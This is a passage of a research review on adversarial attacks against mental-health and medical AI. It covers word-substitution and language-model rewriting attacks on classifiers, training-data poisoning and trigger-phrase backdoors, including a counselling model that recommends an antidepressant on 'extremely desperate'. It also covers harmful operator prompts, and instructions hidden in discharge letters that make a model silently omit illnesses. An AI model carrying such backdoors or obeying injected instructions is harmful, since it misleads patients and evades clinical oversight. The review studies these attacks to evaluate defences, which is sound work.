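The invented post has the same problem. Changing "hopeless" to "pessimistic" replaces a symptom covered by the PHQ-9 with an outlook that many healthy people have, and changing "tired" to "sleepy" can turn months of exhaustion into a late night. A careful reader would probably worry less about the new version, and if so, the classifier was right to lower its estimate. If the attacker could use only the closer synonyms "despairing" and "weary", and the probability fell to 0.72, the classification would not change and the attack would fail.

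If rewording a post changes the classifier's answer, whether the new answer is wrong also depends on what the label describes. If the label records a diagnosis of depression from a clinical interview, rewording the post doesn't change the diagnosis, so "not depressed" is wrong even if a psychiatrist reading the post would agree with it. If the label records the risk that experts saw in the post, a milder version may deserve a lower label.

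Requiring an adversarial edit to preserve the text's meaning makes sense for a person who wants friends to understand a post but doesn't want the platform's classifier to flag it. It also makes sense for a doctor who edits a patient's notes to change an insurer's decision, as in Finlayson and colleagues' opioid example, because other doctors still have to use those notes to treat the patient. Someone who wants to hide depression from everybody has no reason to preserve the meaning and can write about something else.

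In a fair test, clinicians would rate the original and altered posts without knowing which was which. An attack would count as successful only if the model's answer changed and the clinicians' ratings did not. Han and colleagues similarly asked doctors to compare heart recordings. A similarity score is a poor substitute for clinicians' ratings, since deleting "not" from a long post may hardly change the score but can reverse what the post says about the writer's safety.

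### Tests on depression classifiers

Few word-substitution attacks on depression or suicide-risk classifiers appear to have been published. The closest test comes from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories*. They compared posts from a Reddit forum on anxiety and depression with personal stories from other forums and with posts about food. They then took ten words typical of the topics in each training set, and their variants, and either deleted them from the test posts or replaced each with the word "nothing".

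MentalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to mental-health text, was 96% accurate on a mixed set of 3,976 unaltered posts. Both deleting and replacing the topic words had a statistically significant effect on its performance, so it relied on those words to some extent. Reassuringly, ordinary BERT's performance hardly changed when the comparison posts were personal stories. But Tang and colleagues removed the same words from every post, without using a model's output to choose them, and weren't trying to defeat the models. An attacker who picked the most influential words in each post would probably lower performance more.

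The task was also easy. Naive Bayes, a simple method that uses only word counts, distinguished the depression posts from the food posts with 99% accuracy. Even when the comparison posts were personal stories, similarly simple methods scored 93% to 95%. The models may have learned what people discuss on a particular forum rather than how to recognise depression. Ernala and colleagues found that models trained on such indirect labels did poorly on actual patients.

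Putting unrelated text at the start of a post may fool these models more easily than replacing words. The best versions process only the first 128 tokens, which fully covers about half the posts, so if a writer filled those tokens with unrelated text, nothing after them would affect the classification. Tang and colleagues didn't test this, but their results show how much the opening matters, since a BERT model that saw only the first ten tokens was still 82% accurate on the mixed set.

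In *DECK*, Novikova and Shkaruta (2022) applied a "depression checklist" of 23 behavioural tests to depression classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller related model. Each test edits a text in a way whose proper effect is known in advance. For example, swapping "he" and "she" should change nothing, and adding a symptom should not make the model less confident that the writer is depressed. The table shows how often RoBERTa passed five of the tests on tweets labelled by whether the user had reported a diagnosis of depression, and on transcripts of the DAIC-WOZ interviews.

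| Edit | Required result | Tweets | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" becomes "she" | Same answer | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| "I" becomes "they" in a non-depressed text | "Not depressed" | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| "He", "she" and "they" become "I" in a depressed text | "Depressed" | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Added sentence expresses a wish to die | Confidence in depression falls by no more than 0.1 | 73.0% | 78.1% |
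| Added sentence denies suicidal thoughts or mentions a happy family | Confidence in depression rises by no more than 0.1 | 66.1% | 66.8% |

The second row overstates the model's failures. Depressed people tend to use "I" and "me" more often, so removing these words should make a text look less depressed. But the test counts every "depressed" answer as a failure, even when the model had made the same mistake before the edit.

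The fourth row is more worrying, because RoBERTa became clearly less confident of depression in 27% of the tweets after a sentence about wanting to die was added. Novikova and Shkaruta had kept only symptom sentences that most of their models classified as depressed in isolation, so the models could recognise the sentence but didn't always combine it properly with the rest of the text. Even without an attacker, a screening tool with this fault could give a lower score to someone who had just asked for help.

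The same unpredictability makes it harder for someone to appear well on purpose. Adding a cheerful sentence about being full of energy raised RoBERTa's confidence in the depression label by more than 0.1 in about a third of the tweets. An attacker who couldn't see the model's output couldn't tell whether such a sentence had helped.

Other researchers have damaged texts at random. *Evaluating Document-Tuned Transformer Representations for Person-level Mental Health Assessment* (2026) found that performance declined gradually as typing errors, deletions and machine translation into another language and back corrupted more of the text. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) altered 5% to 25% of the characters in Dreaddit, a set of Reddit posts about stress, and every model became less accurate. At 25%, a five-letter word has only a 24% chance of staying intact (0.75⁵), so some decline is inevitable. These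 tests help predict how a model will cope with hurried typing, but not how well it will resist an attacker who misspells only the three words that most affect its classification.

### Letting a language model rewrite the text

An attacker no longer has to choose words one at a time, because a language model can rewrite a whole passage. The best evidence comes from a related task, deciding whether a written statement is true. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used a test set of 505 short autobiographical stories, 262 of which were invented.

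Kleinberg and colleagues attacked an SVM that counted words and short phrases. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, each invented story, the SVM's current estimate for it, and the SVM's ten most important features, including "ago", "year" and "recent". GPT-4o rewrote each story once to make it look true, and the SVM's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%. When GPT-4o was told to fool human readers instead, accuracy fell only to 63%, so the attack's success depended heavily on knowing the target.

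The accuracy of 51%, which is close to guessing, overstates the attack's success, because the SVM had recognised only 46% of the true stories to begin with and the attack did not alter them. The SVM still identified 55% of the invented stories, down from 80%, so the share that passed as true rose from 20% to 45%.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) let attackers see the classifier's answer and confidence after every attempt. The classifier was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and it was 78% accurate on stories from the same collection. Human volunteers and a language model, Llama 3.3, could each rewrite a story up to ten times. They worked only on stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. The table shows how often they changed its answer.

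| Aim | Human volunteers | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama also needed fewer attempts to reach its best version of the lies, averaging 2.4 compared with 4.2 for the volunteers. Pfründer and colleagues think the volunteers deliberately used signs of deception, while Llama made generic changes that happened to signal truth. A depression classifier could have a similar bias. If the classifier rates a language model's ordinary style as healthy, hiding an illness would be easier than feigning one. This is only a possibility, since signs of truthfulness aren't signs of health.

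Rewriting by a language model would matter even if nobody were trying to deceive the classifier. In Kleinberg and colleagues' study, the model turned one story, written in clumsy, partly uncapitalised sentences about a trip to Italy, into fluent prose. Many people now ask a chatbot to correct a message before they send it. If a classifier relies on tone, sentence length or spelling mistakes, the correction could change the person's score.

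After Llama's attacks, ModernBERT was right only 46% of the time, but its AUC had fallen only from 0.86 to 0.77, so it still tended to rank true stories above lies. This is probably because each attack stopped as soon as the answer changed, which left many of the rewritten lies just over the threshold for "true". Raising that threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, until attackers noticed and kept rewriting for longer.

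To check that the rewriting had preserved the meaning, both studies had people judge whether each new version followed realistically from a short summary of the original. Llama's versions passed as well as the originals did, but Pfründer and colleagues had to discard 70 of the volunteers' 293 attempts. This check would be too loose for psychiatric text. A summary such as "the writer is worn out and has lost touch with friends" fits the invented post both before and after the attack, even though removing the word "hopeless" might change a clinician's judgement.

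### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training with word substitutions is slow, since even the 13-word post took 20 queries. A cheaper method is to change the embeddings. The developer has no need to type the result, so it doesn't matter that no word matches it. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding, the usual perturbation is

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Unlike FGSM, this formula keeps the gradient's direction and fixes the total distance at ε. The model then trains on both the original embedding and the altered one.

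Sawhney, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust suicide risk assessment on social media via deep adversarial learning*, applied adversarial training to a model called ASHA, which estimates a person's suicide risk from their history of posts. According to the code page, *asha-jamia*, the data come from 500 Reddit users in nine forums on mental health and suicide. ASHA works in four stages:

1. A language network of the BERT type converts each post into 768 numbers.
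2. A second network, called an LSTM, processes the posts in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. An attention mechanism that takes time into account gives some posts more weight than others.
3. The model assigns the user to one of five levels of increasing risk.
4. During training, the algorithm perturbs the examples and teaches the model to give the correct level anyway. The default ε in the code is 0.1.

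The five levels have an order, so rating a high-risk user one level too low is a smaller mistake than rating them four levels too low. *Towards ordinal suicide ideation detection on social media*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes a model that accounts for this by spreading the training target over neighbouring levels. In a common version of this method, the share for level i is proportional to e^(−α·|i − t|), where t is the correct level. With α = 1.8, the default in ASHA's code, a user at the middle level would have a target of 72% for the correct level, 12% for each neighbour and 2% for each extreme.

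This encourages the model to make small mistakes rather than large ones, but an attacker may need only a small mistake. If a service contacts users rated at the fourth level or above, lowering a user's rating to the third level is enough to prevent contact.

ASHA's F1 score was 64%, two points higher than that of ContextBERT, a comparable model, and four points higher than that of ContextCNN. With only 500 users, a two-point gain may reflect different results for only a handful of people. Neither the paper's abstract nor the options listed for the code mention an attack on the finished model. Sawhney and colleagues say they wanted to improve generalisation by stopping the model from relying on a few specific cues, and used the perturbations to imitate the natural randomness in people's posts. The F1 score is evidence of better generalisation, but not that ASHA would resist someone trying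 to fool it.

An example with two-number embeddings shows why the protection may not reach as far as another real word. Suppose "tired" is at (1.0, 2.0) and the nearest other word, "weary", is at (1.3, 2.4), a distance of 0.5. If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with ε = 0.1 the perturbation is 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.06, 0.08). Training therefore uses the point (1.06, 2.08), which is a fifth of the way from "tired" to "weary". The model learns to give the right answer at this point, which does not correspond to any word, but may still fail when a writer uses "weary".

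A larger ε would cover "weary", but it would also cover every other point within 0.5 of "tired", possibly including words with a different meaning. ASHA has a related problem with whole posts, because rewriting a post can change many of its 768 numbers at once. ASHA's developers could test whether a budget of 0.1 covers even one changed word by editing real posts and measuring how much the numbers change.

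### Generalisation and security

*Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense* distinguishes general robustness, which concerns accidental variation, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate changes. A model can handle accidental variation well and still be easy to attack. Suppose a classifier gives the wrong answer for one in 1,000 rewordings of a post. That is excellent for ordinary users, but an attacker who tries 3,000 rewordings at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). An attacker who uses the model's output to guide the search will need far fewer.

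*Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation* summarises earlier research as showing that gradient-based adversarial training, which perturbs embeddings, improves language models' accuracy and generalisation but adds little protection against attacks. Training on altered texts protects better, though it tends to lower accuracy. If the same holds for mental-health classifiers, researchers who judge them by accuracy alone will tend to choose gradient-based training, even though it protects less.

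Novikova and Shkaruta achieved a much larger gain in generalisation without using gradients. They used their behavioural tests to add information about symptoms to the training data, which raised the F1 score on unfamiliar datasets by up to 53.93%. This could matter more to a clinic than resistance to attack, since every classifier is used on unfamiliar patients but few may ever be attacked. *Suicide Ideation Detection on Social Media During COVID-19* also uses adversarial learning to improve a classifier's features, combined with a second task of recognising emotions.

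Rohei et al. (2025), in *Feature-based enhanced boosting algorithm for depression detection*, come closer to claiming security. Boosting trains a series of models, each focused on the examples the previous one got wrong. Their version, trained on more than 46 million social-media records, was 95% accurate. Adding an "adversarial layer" against synonyms and sarcasm raised accuracy to about 97%.

That removes roughly two-fifths of the errors, a substantial improvement if it holds for new users. But accuracy on a dataset doesn't measure how often a synonym attack would succeed. Synonyms and sarcasm are also different problems. Replacing "tired" with "weary" shouldn't change the classifier's answer, whereas the right answer for "another wonderful day in bed" differs from the one its words suggest. A model that became less sensitive to individual words might handle synonyms better and sarcasm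 worse, and a single accuracy figure wouldn't show this.

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* uses a test that would suit these models better, although its own data are news, reviews and encyclopaedia entries. Its defence makes altered copies of each text by replacing real words. A contrastive loss pulls the network's representation of a text towards that of its altered copy and pushes it away from those of other texts. The test runs four word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler, on the trained model. It measures how often each attack succeeds on texts the model had classified correctly, and what share of the words the attack has to replace.

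For a depression classifier, the second measure would show whether an attacker has to change two words of a 120-word post or twenty. Changing twenty without altering the clinical meaning would be much harder. An attack on a model such as ASHA would have to cover a user's whole history, and a person who softens today's post may be unable to edit what they wrote last month. The history could make the model harder to fool, but only if the attention mechanism still gives the older posts enough weight.

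## Language models used for psychiatric screening

A large language model such as GPT-4o can attempt to recognise depression without the thousands of labelled posts that a BERT classifier usually needs. The developer of the screening tool describes the task in a sentence or two and adds the post, and the model writes a label. However, the model receives the instructions and the post as one piece of text, so instructions within the post may change the label. The model also depends on training data that the developer has never seen.

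### From language model to classifier

In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) told GPT-4o that it was a mental-health expert and asked it to label posts "depression" or "non-depression". GPT-4o was right 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the best classifier trained directly on the posts. But all the non-depressed posts came from a dataset unrelated to mental health, so GPT-4o could do well just by recognising the topic. It was only 65% accurate when it had to choose between depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

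A language model can also supply features to a simpler classifier. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each writer's mental state in a sentence or two, converted the description into 768 numbers, and trained a logistic regression on them. This was the best method for rating depression on four levels of severity, though its accuracy was only 58%. On another dataset, *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between human severity ratings and those of the best models, including GPT-5.1. The benchmark also adds random spelling errors and abbreviations to its texts.

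The third method is fine-tuning, in which developers continue the model's training on examples of the task. To save computing power, they often train only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter.

When a model is prompted to classify a post, the post's writer can try to manipulate it by including instructions in the text. The two-stage method has the same weakness, because a hidden instruction could change GPT-4o's description before the logistic regression receives it. Fine-tuning gives an attacker a second dataset to poison. A model such as MentalBERT, which only converts text into numbers, doesn't follow instructions, but it is still vulnerable to word substitution.

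### False medical facts in the pretraining data

All these methods start from a model that someone else has trained on a large collection of text, much of it from the open web. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on one such collection, The Pile, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, but did as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the original.

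In an experiment described in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and the model's harmful output increased by 4.8%. An attacker could do this without breaking into any system. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes how someone could hide false articles in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see them but programs that gather training text would still collect them. TechSpot reports that neither different prompts nor further training on instructions fixed the poisoned model.

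These results concern medical statements in free text, and may not carry over to classification. A model that has learned falsehoods about vaccines can presumably still recognise signs of depression in a post. To affect screening, the false articles would have to be about psychiatric symptoms, and the model would have to apply what it learned from them when it labelled a post.

Alber and colleagues' defence compares the model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was false. The share of false warnings would rise in ordinary use if harmful statements were rarer than in the test.

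A knowledge graph is also of little use for checking a psychiatric label. A program can use one to look up whether a drug treats depression, but the label "low risk" contains no general medical fact to look up.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training data poisoned hardly matters for backdoors. If poisoning required a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to attack. At 0.001%, an attacker would need 200,000 articles of the length used in the vaccine experiment to poison a collection of 10 trillion tokens.

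"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (Souly et al., 2025) describes 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

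Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that a clinic would be less likely to notice than gibberish. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The finding may not apply to Alber and colleagues' attack, which has no trigger. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean documents, so nothing in them contradicts the backdoor. False articles about vaccines are contradicted by many accurate ones, and a larger training set probably contains more accurate articles.

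Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor planted during pretraining. They did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger if it contrasts with the poisoned data in the right way. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

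They found the same effect in a small image classifier, which is closer to a screening tool because its output is a label. They added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new examples of those four digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data. The classifier almost never made this mistake on digits without the patch.

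Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the attacker's answer. A small example shows how contrast settles the matter. Suppose a linear model represents the task by a feature with the value 3 and the trigger by a feature with the value 1, because the task is more prominent. It gives them the weights a and b. The poisoned examples require an output of 1:

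3a + b = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Regularisation favors small weights, and the pair with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. If the trigger later appears in a different task, the output is only 0.1, and the backdoor seems not to work. Clean examples of the original task, without the trigger, add a second requirement:

3a = 0

Now a must be 0 and b must be 1, so the trigger alone produces the full output.

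This is a problem for a hospital that checks each contribution separately. It might train a test model on a partner's labelled posts, find nothing wrong, and then add its own clean posts, which supply the missing contrast. A safer test would use the same mixture as the final model, though it would still miss any trigger that nobody thought to try. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format, and it required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues did not test it on medical data.

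### A backdoor in a counselling model

A patient can set off a backdoor without knowing it exists. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) studied models that conduct counselling conversations in Chinese. They imagined two attackers who pose as a client and a counsellor and contribute their conversations to a training set. The trigger was the Chinese phrase for "extremely desperate". In the poisoned conversations, the counsellor responded to this phrase by recommending a particular antidepressant.

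With 500 poisoned conversations in their training data, the models named an antidepressant in 82% to 92% of test conversations that contained the trigger phrase. Models without the backdoor never did so in the same conversations. The quality of ordinary counselling, as rated by other language models, hardly changed.

Xia and colleagues describe this as poisoning less than 0.6% of the data, but they counted only the altered replies, as a share of all replies in the clean data. The two clean datasets contained 4,759 and 2,382 conversations, so the attackers added about one poisoned conversation for every ten genuine ones in the first and every five in the second. With 100 poisoned conversations, the success rate was only 8% to 19%. Two people would therefore have to contribute many conversations, although a language model could write them.

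Another attack steered the model, over 15 replies, towards recommending professional assessment or treatment. With 500 poisoned conversations, the model did so in 75% to 93% of its replies. This is often good advice for a desperate client, and a model without the backdoor gave it in 43% to 67% of its replies to the same conversations. The attack therefore raised the rate by 8 to 50 percentage points, and the increase usually shrank as the conversation went on.

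All these results concern advice, but a screening model could perhaps learn to associate the same phrase with "low risk". That might be more dangerous, because the people most likely to use the phrase are those who need help. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an emotional style instead of a fixed phrase. In psychiatric text, such a trigger could affect many more patients, but a developer who tested the model on distressed writing would also be more likely to discover it.

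Screening the training data with two rule-based filters removed none of the poisoned conversations, and screening it with a language model trained to recognise unsafe replies removed 0.4% to 0.6%. A counsellor who recommends an antidepressant doesn't use the kind of language that these filters detect.

Xia and colleagues also tried three defences on one of the finished models, against which the antidepressant attack succeeded 84% of the time. A program that blocked unsafe replies reduced the success rate to 57%. One form of additional safety training reduced it to 51%, while another left it almost unchanged at 85%. The additional training used general examples of safe and unsafe answers, so it may have contained little that could break the link between the phrase and the drug. A rule that blocked every reply naming a drug would probably have stopped this attack completely, but it wouldn't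 stop an attack that causes a false risk rating.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy, which Cui and colleagues tried in their speech model, adds noise to limit how much any one training example can change a model, so it might also protect against poisoning. *DP-CARE* (2025) applies it to a stress classifier for Reddit posts. The classifier takes its features from MentalBERT and trains only 1,538 weights of its own. With the noise, the F1 score for stress fell from 80.58% to 78.08%, which would be a small loss if the noise did protect against poisoning.

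But the guarantee becomes weak very quickly as the number of poisoned posts grows. The study's privacy budget was about 3. Apart from a very small additional allowance, this means that adding or removing one post can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e³, or about 20. For k posts, the limit is

e^(3k)

With five poisoned posts, it is already more than three million, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The noise may still weaken an attack in practice, but the study did not test the classifier on poisoned data.

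### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker who wants to change the model's answers for everyone needs more poisoned data. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight language models, using summaries of 1,200 hospital notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They tried to make the models advise against COVID-19 vaccination, recommend ibuprofen with warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), and order unnecessary scans.

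They attacked each model in two ways. In one, they added a harmful instruction to the hidden prompt that the operator of a medical service sends with each question. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on harmful answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | No attack | Harmful prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
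| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

It is not surprising that the harmful prompts worked, since these models are designed to follow the operator's instructions. One prompt told the model to add an MRI and several other tests to its list. The attack matters because patients and doctors usually can't see the prompt. A dishonest operator of a screening service could just as easily tell the model to give borderline patients a positive result.

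The fine-tuning attack became more effective as the share of poisoned examples rose, and for some scans its effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding, but Yang and colleagues used no trigger. Without one, a clean answer that recommends the vaccine directly contradicts a poisoned answer that advises against it, so clean data weakens the attack.

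It should also be easier to detect. The poisoned models did nearly as well as clean ones on most general medical benchmarks, but anyone who asked them about the vaccine would soon have noticed the problem. Similarly, a screening model that underestimated everyone's suicide risk would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

Yang and colleagues looked for traces of the attack in the models' weights. Adapters trained on poisoned data tended to have larger maximum weights than clean ones, but a hospital that downloads a single model has no clean version for comparison. They also tried shrinking the weights, which lowered the attack's success rate for X-rays from 100% to 72% but worked less well on other tasks. Adapter weights are usually small, and the formula they used reduces small weights by only about 0.2% to 1.6%. It is surprising that such a small change had any effect, so the result needs to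 be replicated.

Rewording the input before it reached the model lowered the average attack success rate on GPT-4o by 33 percentage points for harmful prompts and 43 points for poisoned fine-tuning. On Llama 3.3, the reductions were only 6 and 17 points. The attacker could also prepare for this defence by including reworded questions in the poisoned data. Rewording then lowered the success rate by only 10 points on GPT-4o and raised it by one point on Llama, which shows why defences need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them.

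Someone who distributes a model can also edit its weights directly. Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, without changing its performance on other biomedical tasks (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*).

### Instructions hidden in a patient's record

An attacker who can't change the model, its training data or the operator's prompt may still be able to plant instructions in text that the model will process. This is called prompt injection. The text could be a patient's message, a referral letter or a web page that the model retrieves. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoning for systems that retrieve documents or act on their own.

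Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Prompt-injection attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials overall and in 91.7% of those with the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide during pregnancy.

Tasks with a fixed set of answers may be harder to manipulate. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) tested small language models on three public-health datasets with multiple-choice answers. Inserting false information lowered accuracy by 6.8 to 8.0 points, whereas changing the medical vocabulary lowered it by at most 1.8 points on average. These tasks are closer to psychiatric screening than the advice experiments, but inserting false information is different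 from ordering the model to choose a particular answer. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, includes harmful instructions in retrieved documents, and triage is one of its tasks.

A successful injection can be hard to see in the model's answer. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and gave them to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Some instructions were to leave out the patient's illnesses, and others were to recommend a particular drug. The team inserted each instruction either as a style guide in the middle of the letter or with control tokens, the markers that normally structure a model's input.

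They then compared two ways of detecting the attack. In both, another language model acted as judge without seeing the letter. It read either Gemma's answer or a separate program's written description of Gemma's internal activations. The table shows how many attacks the judge detected.

| Hidden instruction | Delivery | From the answer | From the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out illnesses | Style guide | 4% | 98% |
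| Leave out illnesses | Control tokens | 2% | 90% |
| Recommend a drug | Style guide | 24% | 78% |
| Recommend a drug | Control tokens | 0% | 14% |

No more than 4% of unaltered letters triggered false alarms. Two doctors who read a sample of the answers also missed nearly all the omissions, because a short, reassuring summary looks normal to someone who hasn't read the letter. In psychiatry, the missing item might be a recent suicide attempt. A risk label gives a reader even less information than a summary, so monitoring the activations could be particularly useful for classifiers, although Hauke and colleagues tested only free text.

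The last row of the table shows a serious gap, because in that version of the attack Gemma recommended the drug for all 50 patients. With Llama 3.3, the judge flagged 12% of both these attacks and the unaltered letters, so the method did not distinguish between them. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a hospital usually doesn't have when it uses a commercial model over the internet.

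Hauke and colleagues report that input filters catch 60% to 80% of injections, and that more elaborate protections stop up to 95% of known attack patterns but leave substantial gaps against new ones. Adversarial training might close some of these gaps. Baidal, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Guardians of Trust*, propose training mental-health models to reject manipulated prompts, but did not test the idea. A test would have to include kinds of instruction absent from the training data, and check that the model did not reject a real patient's message because it contained a request such as "please don't put this in my file".

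## Adversarial training judged by diagnostic accuracy and by doctors

The tests of adversarial training closest to clinical use come from radiology, where large collections of scans exist and doctors can judge what a model has learned. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one that attacked heart recordings, trained a 50-layer network and had doctors judge what it had learned. The training data were 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 MRI slices of knees with and without ligament injuries, and 6,691 patches from CT scans of the lungs.

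The training attack was white-box PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.005 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is little more than one of the 256 shades of grey in an ordinary digital image. Adversarial training made the network much harder to fool, but it significantly lowered the AUC on the knee and lung images. The AUC fell less on the X-rays, where the network had far more training examples.

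*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022) gives exact figures for a similar comparison. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues trained networks of different depths on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The table shows the accuracy of their shallowest and deepest adversarially trained networks, which had 8 and 50 layers. The attack budget differed between the three types of image.

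| Images | Layers | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 8 | 97.4% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Chest | 50 | 96.9% | 89.9% | 61.1% |
| Skin | 8 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 82.4% |
| Skin | 50 | 95.2% | 89.6% | 74.9% |
| Retina | 8 | 95.5% | 78.1% | 47.3% |
| Retina | 50 | 95.2% | 88.7% | 68.0% |

For ordinary training, the table lists the same accuracy figures on unaltered skin images as on unaltered retinal scans. This looks like a copying error, so the exact loss on retinal scans is uncertain. But every network in the table lost between 3 and 17 points of accuracy on unaltered images after adversarial training.

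Losses of this size are normal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained classifiers of everyday photographs with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Only two of the 184 models with a match were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

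Rodriguez and colleagues also found that a simple five-layer network resisted weaker attacks without adversarial training. On chest X-rays it kept 88% accuracy under a PGD attack that reduced the ordinary 50-layer network to 1%. They therefore advise hospitals without security expertise to choose the smallest model that performs adequately. However, they picked the attack strength that produced the widest gap, and the attacks on EEGNet showed that a small network isn't always safe.

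### Why robustness costs accuracy

A model can diagnose accurately by combining many faint signs that an attacker can easily reverse. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, showed that medical images contain such signs. They used PGD to alter each training image until a network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a specialist, these would look like unaltered images with the wrong labels.

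A new network trained only on these images reached 59% accuracy on unaltered slides of nine tissue types, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% at detecting pneumonia on X-rays, where guessing would give 50%, even though the images should have taught it nothing useful. It must have learned from the tiny changes that PGD had made, so those changes resemble patterns that really differ between the classes.

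A calculation with invented numbers shows what happens when a model has to give up such patterns. Suppose 1,000 connections in a brain scan each differ by 0.02 on average between patients and healthy people, and each has a standard deviation of 0.2 within both groups. One connection is nearly useless, because the groups are only 0.1 standard deviations apart. If the connections vary independently, all of them together separate the groups by

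0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations

With equal groups, that allows an accuracy of about 94%. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can move each patient to the midpoint between the groups, which reduces accuracy to 50%. With a budget of 0.02, the attacker can swap the two groups' averages, and accuracy falls to 6%. A robust model has to ignore all 1,000 connections, which leaves it no basis for a diagnosis if the disorder has no stronger signs.

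Adversarial training may reduce diagnostic accuracy more in psychiatry than in radiology, because the known brain-scan differences between psychiatric groups are mostly small and spread over many connections. A collapsed lung, by contrast, changes a large part of an X-ray.

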